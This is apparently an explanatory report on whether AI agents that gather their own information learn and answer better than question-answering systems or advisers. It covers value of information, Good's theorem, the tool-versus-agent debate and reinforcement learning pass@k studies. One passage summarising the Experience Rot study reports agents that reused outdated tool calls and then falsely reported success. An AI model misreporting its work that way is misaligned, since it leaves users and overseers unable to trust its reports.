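# Active information gathering: do agents learn and answer better than question-answering systems?

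## What is being compared

Active information gathering means choosing which observations to make instead of learning from whatever data happen to be available. Statisticians study it as experimental design, and machine learning researchers study it as active learning. Some AI systems only answer questions from the data they already have, while others run their own searches, ask their own questions and carry out their own experiments. Some writers claim that systems that gather their own information will know more and answer better, apart from any saving in time or labour, but others dispute this.

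### Three arrangements

Suppose a factory makes water pumps with rubber seals from four suppliers, A to D. Pumps begin to leak, and the manager wants to know which supplier's seals caused the fault. Customer returns show that pumps with supplier C's seals leak about three times as often as the rest. However, the factory fits C's seals almost only on its night line, where workers use an older press, and a badly set press can also cause leaks.

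A question-answering system, or oracle, answers from the data it has and does not gather more. From the ledger and the returns, it might conclude that C is the likely cause, with a probability of perhaps 60%, and that the old press is the main alternative. That may be the best answer those records allow. More computing time would not improve it much, because C's seals and the old press nearly always occur together.

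An adviser recommends which query or experiment to run next, and people run it and report the result. It might propose that staff fit thirty of C's seals on the day line and thirty of A's on the night line, then pressure-test all sixty pumps. Once staff enter the readings, the adviser can revise its estimate and make another recommendation.

An agent chooses and carries out its own queries or experiments and uses each result to choose the next. With control of an automated test rig, it could run the same sixty pumps itself. If C's seals leaked on the day line too, it could then test C's production batches one at a time, with nobody approving the steps in between. The adviser and the agent may well make the same choices, but they differ in who carries them out and how the results come back.

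These terms only partly match those in the literature, which mostly sorts systems by their goals and by how far people can control them. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A comparison about information also requires that the system does nothing to add to its data. A product can also change category. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT, as launched in November 2022, as an oracle, but put the customised versions that OpenAI released a year later in a different category because users could link them to actions. A chat assistant is a question-answering system when web search is switched off, but it is an agent, as far as searching goes, when it can choose its own searches.

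### Three things a system may choose

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word and writes an answer by predicting one word after another. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the examples, and these numbers normally stay fixed while the model answers. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For the pump factory, one line of a policy could be "If C's seals leak on the day line, test C's batches next".

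With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three choices that discussions of "agents" often run together.

A system may choose its training examples. The factory might have ten thousand photographs of worn seals and an engineer with time to label the cause of wear in two hundred of them. In active learning the system picks which two hundred the engineer labels, while in passive learning it has no influence over the choice.

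A system may also choose its queries after training, looking things up or asking people questions to handle a particular request. One-shot retrieval, which searches once with the user's own question and answers from the results, involves almost no choice, so it belongs with question-answering systems. Iterative search, in which each query depends on earlier results, belongs with agents.

Finally, a system may choose experiments on the world. Someone or something changes the conditions and records what happens, as when the factory moves C's seals to the day line.

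Each of these choices can arise under any of the three arrangements:

| What is open to choice | Question-answering system | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Learns from whichever photographs the factory has already labelled | Lists the photographs most worth labelling; staff pass them to the engineer | Sends photographs to the engineer itself, picking each in the light of earlier labels |
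| Queries while answering | Answers from the documents in its input | Names the maintenance log to consult; staff paste in the pages | Searches the logs itself and follows up what it finds |
| Experiments | Answers from past test results | Recommends a swap of seals; staff run it and report | Runs the swap on the test rig and plans the next test from the result |

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay in favour of agents, Gwern Branwen counts all three among the benefits of agency. He lists selecting training data, active learning, designing experiments, adaptive experiments, and using outside resources such as databases and the Internet. He also lists choices about a system's own workings, such as how long to keep computing on a hard input. Those choices affect how well a system uses its information but bring in no new information.

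Evidence about one of the three choices does not necessarily apply to the others, because they draw on different sources. An active learner usually picks from a pool of existing examples, and a labeller who knows the answer supplies the label. A search can find only what somebody has written down; if nobody has ever tried C's seals on the day line, the maintenance logs cannot show how they perform there. An experiment can produce a fact that no document contains, and it can separate two causes that always appear together in the records, but it uses up materials and may do damage. Better training examples also alter every later answer, whereas a good search may improve only the current one. A finding that choosing which examples to label halves the labelling work is therefore weak evidence that a fifth web search will improve a report, and even weaker evidence that a machine can run a laboratory.

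### What an observation is worth

Decision theorists have a standard measure for the benefit of finding something out before acting. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after the observation, minus the value of the best decision now:

VOI = E_x [ max_a E(U | a, x) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here *a* stands for the options, *x* for the possible results of the observation and *U* for the payoff. The first term averages over results because the decision-maker does not yet know the result. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, an article in decision analysis, cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the version in expected money. It also shows that, for risk-averse people, alternative versions of the measure can rank two sources of information differently when the sources belong to separate decisions. Using plain expected payoffs avoids this problem.

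Suppose option A pays 50 for certain, and option B pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B pays 40 on average, so A is the better choice without more information. Now suppose the decision-maker can first run a perfect test, which Gross's university lecture notes, *Value of Information*, define as one that is always correct. With probability 0.4 the test shows that B will pay, and the decision-maker takes B and receives 100. With probability 0.6 it shows that B will fail, and the decision-maker takes A and receives 50. The decision-maker now receives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average, so the test is worth up to 70 − 50 = 20. If it costs 5 to run, the net gain is 15.

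The same subtraction works for losses. In *Introduction to the Value of Information And the XLTree™ Software*, a person faces a 10% chance of rain and can protect a suit with a $25 umbrella. Without a forecast, the average cost is $10. With a perfect forecast, the person buys the umbrella only when rain is coming, so the average cost falls to $2.50 and the forecast is worth $7.50.

The value of a test depends heavily on what the decision-maker already believes. If the probability that B pays were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the best choice without a test would be B, with an average of 90, and the perfect test would raise the average only to 95. For any probability *p* that B pays, the perfect test is worth 50*p* when *p* is below one half and 50(1 − *p*) when it is above. Its value peaks at 25, when A and B look equally good. Further observation therefore adds little when existing records leave little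 doubt about the right choice.

The value of a test also depends on its accuracy. If the test is right 80% of the time, whichever way B will turn out, it favours B in 44% of cases. B then pays with a probability of about 0.73, so the decision-maker should take B in those cases and A in the other 56%. The average payoff is 60, which makes the test worth 10, half the value of the perfect one. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result leaves B no better than A. Such a test still reduces uncertainty, so expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty measured in bits, is different from the value of information. Similarly, if the factory manager intends to drop supplier C whatever the pressure tests show, the tests may be informative but have no value for that decision.

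The formula has no term for who makes the observation. A question-answering system can calculate that the perfect test is worth 20, but the decision-maker stays at 50 until somebody runs it. An adviser whose recommendation people follow and an agent that acts alone both add the full 20, provided the test is the same and the result comes back intact. Any informational advantage the agent has over the adviser must therefore come from differences in which tests are run, how accurately the results come back, or how often one result leads to another test.

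### Where the dispute came from

The argument began in discussions of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a machine with the goal of answering questions would also acquire the subgoal of obtaining the information it needed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute for overlooking a safer design, which he called a tool. His model was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and execute it. He added that a tool that needed more data could explain why and suggest how to collect them, which makes it an adviser in the terms used here. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* treated the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle".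 The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he held that oracles and more active types of AI could more or less emulate one another, and so did not differ in their ultimate capabilities. Gwern Branwen's essay, to which LessWrong's *Tool AI* page records a link from May 2019, disagrees and argues that agents will be better at inference and learning as well as at acting.

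### The three positions

Much of this exchange concerned safety or money, and neither topic settles what a system can learn. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's post, one commenter thought Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could, for the economic value. That is evidence about what companies want to build, but a company may prefer an agent that knows no more than an adviser because the agent saves staff the work of running the tests.

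There are three positions on the narrower question of information. Gwern holds that agents have an informational advantage, since a system that picks its own observations can concentrate on what it has not yet learned. A rival view is that learning from existing records is enough. Many factories have had leaking seals, and a model that has learned from their reports might identify the fault in C's seals without a new test. The third position starts from Karnofsky's tool and holds that a system that only recommends what to ask or test provides the whole advantage, because the advantage comes from choosing the right test and people can carry it out.

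Whether existing records are enough depends on how many observations an agent saves by choosing them well instead of taking them at random or in bulk. It also depends on coverage, which is how well the records represent the situations and actions a good policy would involve. If the factory has never run C's seals on the day line, ten more years of similar records may not answer the question.

Those who favour agents and those who think advice is enough disagree about how many rounds of queries are needed. A round is one batch of queries whose results come back before the next batch begins. If a single large batch does nearly as well as a long chain of tests, staff can run an adviser's whole plan in a week and lose little. If each test must wait for the last result, the plan may need dozens of exchanges between system and staff, and it matters how many of the recommended tests people skip,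 alter or report wrongly. A practical question for both advisers and agents is whether current models are good at choosing what to ask.

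## The argument that agents will know more

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, makes the main case that agents have an informational advantage. Gwern uses "Tool AI" to mean a system limited to computation, whose answers people review and act on. This includes both question-answering systems and advisers, as this report uses those terms. He gives an economic reason why agents will replace such tools, but he puts more weight on his claim that agents are better at inference and learning. He argues that a method that can learn which actions to take can also learn which data to look at. He expects the best tool to be no better than the best agent, and "probably worse, and possibly much worse".

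### Why choosing observations could help

Part of the argument is that data points differ greatly in value. Most examples lie far from any decision boundary (the line where a system's answer changes from one category to another), and the system already predicts them well. It learns almost nothing from more examples of the same kind, but may learn a lot from a single example in an unfamiliar region. Gwern imagines an image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It can score well by answering "dog" every time, and it needs more photographs of cats. Gwern also cites mathematical results, some for toy problems, on how many fewer labels a learner needs when it chooses which examples to label.

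Records of human behaviour also leave out the situations that people avoid. Experts rarely make the worst mistakes, so their records rarely show what happens after one. Gwern gives the example of the ladder in the board game Go, a chase across the board that a strong player abandons once it is clearly lost. A program that has learned only from human games can struggle badly when an opponent keeps playing the ladder out, because nothing like it appears in its data. An agent would have run into those positions while exploring and learned the right replies. How serious the gaps are depends on who made the records, since a collection of beginners' games would contain plenty of bad moves. The theory of offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning a policy from a fixed record, covers how far a learner can make up for missing data.

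The last argument is that an agent can find and repeat successes that are rare in random data. A robot arm needs a long series of finely adjusted movements to grip an object, and a dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grip. Suppose a grip takes ten steps, with ten possible movements at each step and only one that works. A random sequence succeeds once in ten billion attempts on average. A learner that can tell after each step whether it chose correctly needs at most a hundred trials. It can also repeat a success and build on it, whereas a random dataset that happened to include one grip would be unlikely to include another.

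The saving in this example depends on feedback after each step. If the arm learns only at the end whether it has gripped the object, it must again search among ten billion sequences. Gwern acknowledges this problem in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that an agent exploring through occasional random moves "might as well not be an agent". He also observes that a Go program would learn far more from human games than from random boards, because people's games concentrate on the tiny share of positions that good play reaches. This also supports the rival view, because it means human records already contain many of the rare successes that a learner would otherwise have to find.

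### AlphaGo and its successors

Gwern's historical example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Gwern credits this self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman strength, because self-play let the program explore tactics and positions that never appeared in the human games. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then the world's second-ranked player, in four games out of five.

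Later programs needed less human input. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* describes the successor, AlphaGo Zero, as completely self-taught. It started from random moves and the rules of the game, and after about three days it beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, a book excerpt in Vietnamese. The next version, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. John Langford of Microsoft Research had doubted that AlphaGo's method would carry over to other board games, noting in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that one of its main components was already known to work unusually well in Go. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, matched its results without being told the rules.

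These programs are good evidence that a learner can find rare successes for itself and fill gaps in human records, but weaker evidence about gathering information. The rules of Go determine the result of every sequence of moves, so a program that has the rules already has, in principle, everything there is to know about the game. Self-play works out what the rules imply. The factory cannot use self-play to discover whether C's seals leak on the day line, because the answer depends on the rubber. MuZero comes closer to gathering information, since it had to learn from play what its moves led to, but it could run an enormous number of trials without damaging anything.

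### Can the option to observe do harm?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. The agent can do better than the tool when other actions help.

This is correct as a claim about the best possible policy, because adding options to a set cannot make its best member worse. But training a real system may not find the best policy, so Gwern adds two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also allows that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

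The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that gives the argument a firmer basis. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out a version in which a person must choose one of several options and can first make an observation that costs nothing. After seeing the result, the person revises probabilities by Bayes's rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Good proved that the value of information is never negative, meaning that observing first never gives a lower expected utility than choosing at once.

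The proof is short. Let P(H_i) be the probability of hypothesis *i*, let E_k be the possible results of the observation, and let u_ij be the utility of option *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. The two expected utilities are:

Choosing at once: max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

Observing first: Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

The expressions differ only in the position of "max". Someone who chooses at once must pick a single option for all results, while someone who observes first can pick the best option for each result. The observer could still pick the same option every time, so their total cannot be smaller.

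The earlier example shows how large the difference is. Option A pays 50 for certain, option B pays 100 with probability 0.4, and a test of B is right 80% of the time. Each entry below is the probability of a test result multiplied by the average payoff after that result.

| | Test favours B | Test favours A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Always take B | 32 | 8 | 40 |
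| Take the better option for each result | 32 | 28 | 60 |

The totals are equal if one option is best, or joint best, whatever the result.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to the evidence used. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989, online 2022) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a dial glimpsed in poor light.

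The theorem supports part of Gwern's argument, since it shows that a free observation cannot make an ideal reasoner worse off in expectation. But it only compares making an observation with not making it, so it does not show that agents learn more than other systems, or whether ten tests chosen by an agent are more useful than ten thousand existing records. Good even counted consulting one's existing records as an observation, so the theorem favours reading the factory's ledger as well as running a new test.

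### Where the theorem stops applying

Gathering information can cost more than the information is worth. In the example, a perfect test is worth 20, so anyone who pays 25 for it loses 5 on average. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes an agent whose score rises when its predictions improve and falls with the resources it uses to observe, act, compute and maintain memory. Csaky predicts that an agent that decides when to observe, act or think will outperform a fixed schedule with the same total budget. He says it would count against this prediction if the agent did no better than a well-tuned schedule, because the effort of deciding would have used up the benefit. The paper is a research agenda, so the prediction is still untested.

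The proof assumes that observing doesn't change the payoffs of the options, but an observation can also alter the thing observed. If pressure-testing weakens the seals that the factory later ships, the manager may be worse off for having tested them, even if the test was free. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

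Good's decision-maker also makes ideal use of every result, which real learners do not. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared language-model agents with college students (21 to 30 per game) in games whose rules the players had to discover. In the fixed games, a player's successive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a poor attempt, people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The study suggests that people may explore more broadly. However, these figures for people come from the three best players, so they exaggerate the gap between agents and an average student. An agent beat the best human score in two of the games, and in one of those some people had reduced or stopped their testing.

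The most serious limit is that Good's theorem uses the decision-maker's own probabilities to calculate the gain, and these may come from a wrong model of the world. Suppose the person in the example believes that the test is right 80% of the time, but a broken gauge makes it favour A or B at random. The person takes B half the time, for an average of 40, and A the other half, for 50. The overall average is 45, although the person expected 60 and would have received 50 without the test.

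Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, found a similar failure in working agents. They let agents build up experience with software tools, in forms such as conversation histories, memory files and notes, then changed the tools without warning. The experienced agents failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated the call that had worked before, even when the tool's description showed the change, and then reported success. More experience made the problem worse, and announcing the update barely helped. Experience did make agents succeed when the documentation was incomplete, but an agent that has gathered a lot of information may stop checking whether it is still correct.

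Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He also writes that their sample efficiency, meaning how much they learn from a given amount of data, "can be better or worse". Some parts of an agent will learn from fewer examples, but training the parts that make the choices also takes data. He claims that agents do better in the long run, and that their lead probably grows with larger datasets and harder tasks. An agent could therefore know less than a question-answering system for some time before overtaking it.

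### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make a more recent version of the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot take AI far beyond them. They expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and human data cannot contain a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered. Also, when people judge a system's proposals before anyone has tried them, the system cannot learn to prefer good ideas that the judges underrate.

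Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past those ideas by running experiments and revising their theories, and Silver and Sutton think AI must do the same. This is a stronger argument for agents than the shortage of good data, which shows only that developers need new data. A sensor that doesn't choose what it records would supply that too.

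They propose that a system should learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years instead of from human data, acting on its surroundings and observing them directly. Its rewards should come from measured consequences instead of human opinions given in advance. It should also plan with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions and is corrected when the predictions fail. One of their examples is a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and heart rate, recommends a gym, and checks whether the user's heart rate changes as predicted.

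That assistant counts as an adviser here because the user decides whether to go to the gym. It still learns from the outcome if it receives data on what happened. Similarly, Gwern thinks Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, may really be an agent, because drivers follow its directions and send back traffic data, and he assumes that Google constantly runs experiments on them. Part of the benefit that both works attribute to agency may therefore come from feedback.

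Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. As in Go, every attempt could be checked easily and reliably. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. *Echo* (2026) describes the difficulty for agents now in use: they collect much experience, but nothing in their surroundings automatically shows whether an action achieved what the user wanted. Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, error rates and exam results, and that users' feedback can adjust which of them count. They also expect an experienced agent to adapt when equipment fails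 or society changes. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested failed to adapt when their tools changed.

Both men restated the position in 2026. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake". They argued that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On this view, a fixed record would be insufficient even if human data never ran out. Silver appears more willing to rely on simulation. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, he told *WIRED* in April 2026 that the next major advance would come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience. If Sutton and Javed are right about simulators, simulated experience cannot replace observing the world.

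Both men also have a commercial interest in the argument. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, and Silver has left DeepMind to start one called Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe language models can make a lot of progress.

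## The argument that learning from existing records is enough

A language model learns mostly by predicting text that people have already written, and it does not choose that text. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak concluded from this that a system can be highly intelligent without being an agent. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims. Barak thinks a text predictor can similarly add intelligence to a person or AI agent that uses it. Many problems suit a predictor because a question is text and its answer is a continuation of that text.

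When readers pointed Barak to Gwern's essay, he replied that his claim was about where agents' ability comes from, and that he was not disputing that they are useful or that people will build them. He holds that intelligence grows with the computing power used in training, and that for turning computation into intelligence "it's hard to beat training for predictions on static data". A developer can then turn the predictor into an agent with a little more training and some instructions. In his example of a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing.

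Prediction is efficient because the model is tested on every word in a document that already exists. An agent may take thousands of actions before it learns whether they worked, and it has to wait for the world to respond. Barak argued that nobody could take 3.6 trillion training steps by acting and waiting for rewards. The figure is probably the number of text fragments, since one training step normally uses many of them, but the comparison still holds. At one reward per second, 3.6 trillion rewards would take about 114,000 years, or 11 years with ten thousand copies of the agent running in parallel.

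However, the share of computing an activity uses does not measure how much knowledge it provides. Sixty pressure tests on pumps need almost no computing, yet they could answer a question that trillions of words leave open. Barak's estimate also dates from 2023. More recently, in *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) credit recent progress in reasoning and coding models largely to reinforcement learning.

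### Pooled records and other people's experiments

Another argument for existing records is their size. Early critics of Gwern's essay observed that the largest public datasets for machine translation held two to three million sentences, and that Google's own datasets were a hundred to a thousand times larger. A translation app on one phone would never process that much text. A fleet of cars also records far more driving than any single car. Developers can collect these records, train a new version on them and test it before release, so no individual device has to learn during use.

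Gwern replied that the cars are already acting in the world, so their records are a poor example of learning without agents. He also argued that another million hours of motorway driving would add little, because accident rates depend on rare events. Agents can pool their experience too, so the size of the pool does not by itself favour either side.

A large pool does offer variety. One factory may fit supplier C's seals only on its night line, but among a thousand factories, a few will have fitted them on a newer press for unrelated reasons. Their records could separate the two causes without a new test, but if no factory has done this, the larger pool doesn't help.

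Written records also include deliberate experiments. A model that reads a medical trial report or an engineer's test log learns what happened when somebody changed one thing and held others constant, without running the test itself. The experimenters often chose those tests carefully, so a passive learner gets some of the benefit of their active learning. It may even learn from such reports how to choose a test.

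### Does practice add abilities?

If acting teaches a model much that its records did not, practising on problems should enable it to solve some that it could not solve before. Researchers have looked for this effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The model at the start of this training is called the base model. In some studies it has learned only to predict text, and in others it has already had further training, for example in following instructions.

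The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 is a rough guide to which problems the model can solve at all. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts with no correct answer.

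Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), mainly from the Qwen2.5 family. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition-level mathematics problems:

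| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@256, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter base model, given many attempts, solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses, because the researchers read the reasoning behind 25 school-level problems that a base model had solved only rarely and found at least one valid solution for 24.

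Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It clearly outperformed its base model across the whole range of *k*. Learning from a fixed record expanded the set of problems the model could solve, which practice had not done. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the record was partly the product of another system's practice.

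The training method helps explain the result. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a related theoretical limit, which is that improving much on the base model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many checks of its answers.

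### Replies and newer results

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that longer, carefully controlled training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, although better answer formatting accounted for much more of the improvement.

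Longer training does not guarantee a gain. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through its practice problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute the fall to practice on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More practice on it can barely raise that figure, but can still make the model's answers less varied.

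Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so a falling total can hide real gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. It is harder to say whether the gains are new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

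*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence of something new. A model trained with its method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one solved, and both of those models assigned its solutions low probability. Three problems is a small sample, and the paper leaves further study to later work.

Some of the larger gains depended on outside help. Cai and colleagues first found problems at the edge of what a model could solve, then supplied a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them before each round of practice. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions are a record, so this result supports learning from records as much as practice.

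In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) helped a model learn by giving it partial credit. Before training, the model solved one AIME problem 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to 10.2%, and also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. But at 3.9% per attempt, the base model already had about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts. The researchers also trained a version of the model away from the right answer. It started at 0% and stayed there, although partial credit taught it some of the steps. Rewarding the steps also required someone to know the solution.

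Most of the other recent experiments favour Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model with its trained version on 30 problems. The trained model was 2.1 percentage points better with one attempt, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts.

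To control what a model knew before practice, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or by either method at random. Each version then practised on longer puzzles. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only version and 50% for the backward-only one, while the version taught both methods reached at least 95% and learned which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new method emerge from practice. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that practice improved separate mathematical skills but rarely taught models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

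The marks from the checking program still carry useful information. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training for correct answers with training that only makes a model favour the answers it is already likely to give. In models with three to four billion parameters, training for correct answers did much better than the other method, which brought limited gains.

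These experiments mostly concern problems that a model can solve by thinking. As with self-play in Go, the problem already determines the answer, and the only outside information that practice adds is a grade. Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit they found might come from weak exploration or a lack of extended interaction with an environment, and they pointed to Silver and Sutton's proposal as a possible way past it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes training that stays close to the base model, which mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, from interaction that brings in outside feedback, which can extend what the model can do.

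*KARL* (2026) is an early test with an agent that searches documents. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. In a related experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed sixteen times became solvable at least some of the time. On one test the trained agent also retrieved 37% more distinct documents than the base model, so practice may have improved its information gathering as well as its reasoning. But the comparison stopped at sixteen attempts, and many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to catch up with their trained versions.

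The evidence suggests that practice with right-or-wrong marks mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes adds a little to them. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, so it may not apply to the largest ones. Pass@256 also understates how much reliability matters to a user, because someone with 256 different answers and no way to check them gains little from knowing that one is probably right.

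### What the position concedes

A fixed record cannot contain facts that arose after its collection ended. It also lacks private facts, such as the settings of the factory's old press, unless someone adds them. But both kinds of fact may already exist in another record, so a single retrieval or a pasted document can often provide them, and a system that gets facts this way is still a question-answering system.

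The argument must concede more on questions that nobody has tested. Barak imagined giving a model all the past year's physics papers from a public archive and asking it to predict the next one. A strong enough predictor could in principle write a paper that derives a result from known equations. It could also estimate the likely values in a paper that reports a new measurement, but somebody would still have to take the measurement. Somebody would also have to measure the leak rate of C's seals on the day line, unless another factory has tried the same thing or the answer follows from well-understood properties of the rubber.

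Several parts of the argument can be tested. If large records usually cover what matters, policies learned from them should perform about as well as policies learned with new trials, and choosing which examples to label should save little labeling. If a model can infer most missing facts from what it has read, searching once should work nearly as well as searching repeatedly. Barak's own claim could still be true even if agents did better in all these comparisons, because an agent may choose good searches and experiments because of what its predictor learned from existing text.

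## The argument that advice on what to ask is enough

If a system's skill at choosing tests comes from its predictor, it may not matter who runs the tests. Karnofsky's description of software makes this claim precise. A program first calculates which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a dataset *D*. A tool then displays *A*, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions, whereas an agent executes *A*. He held that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software. For instance, Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can also just list its top answers with their scores.

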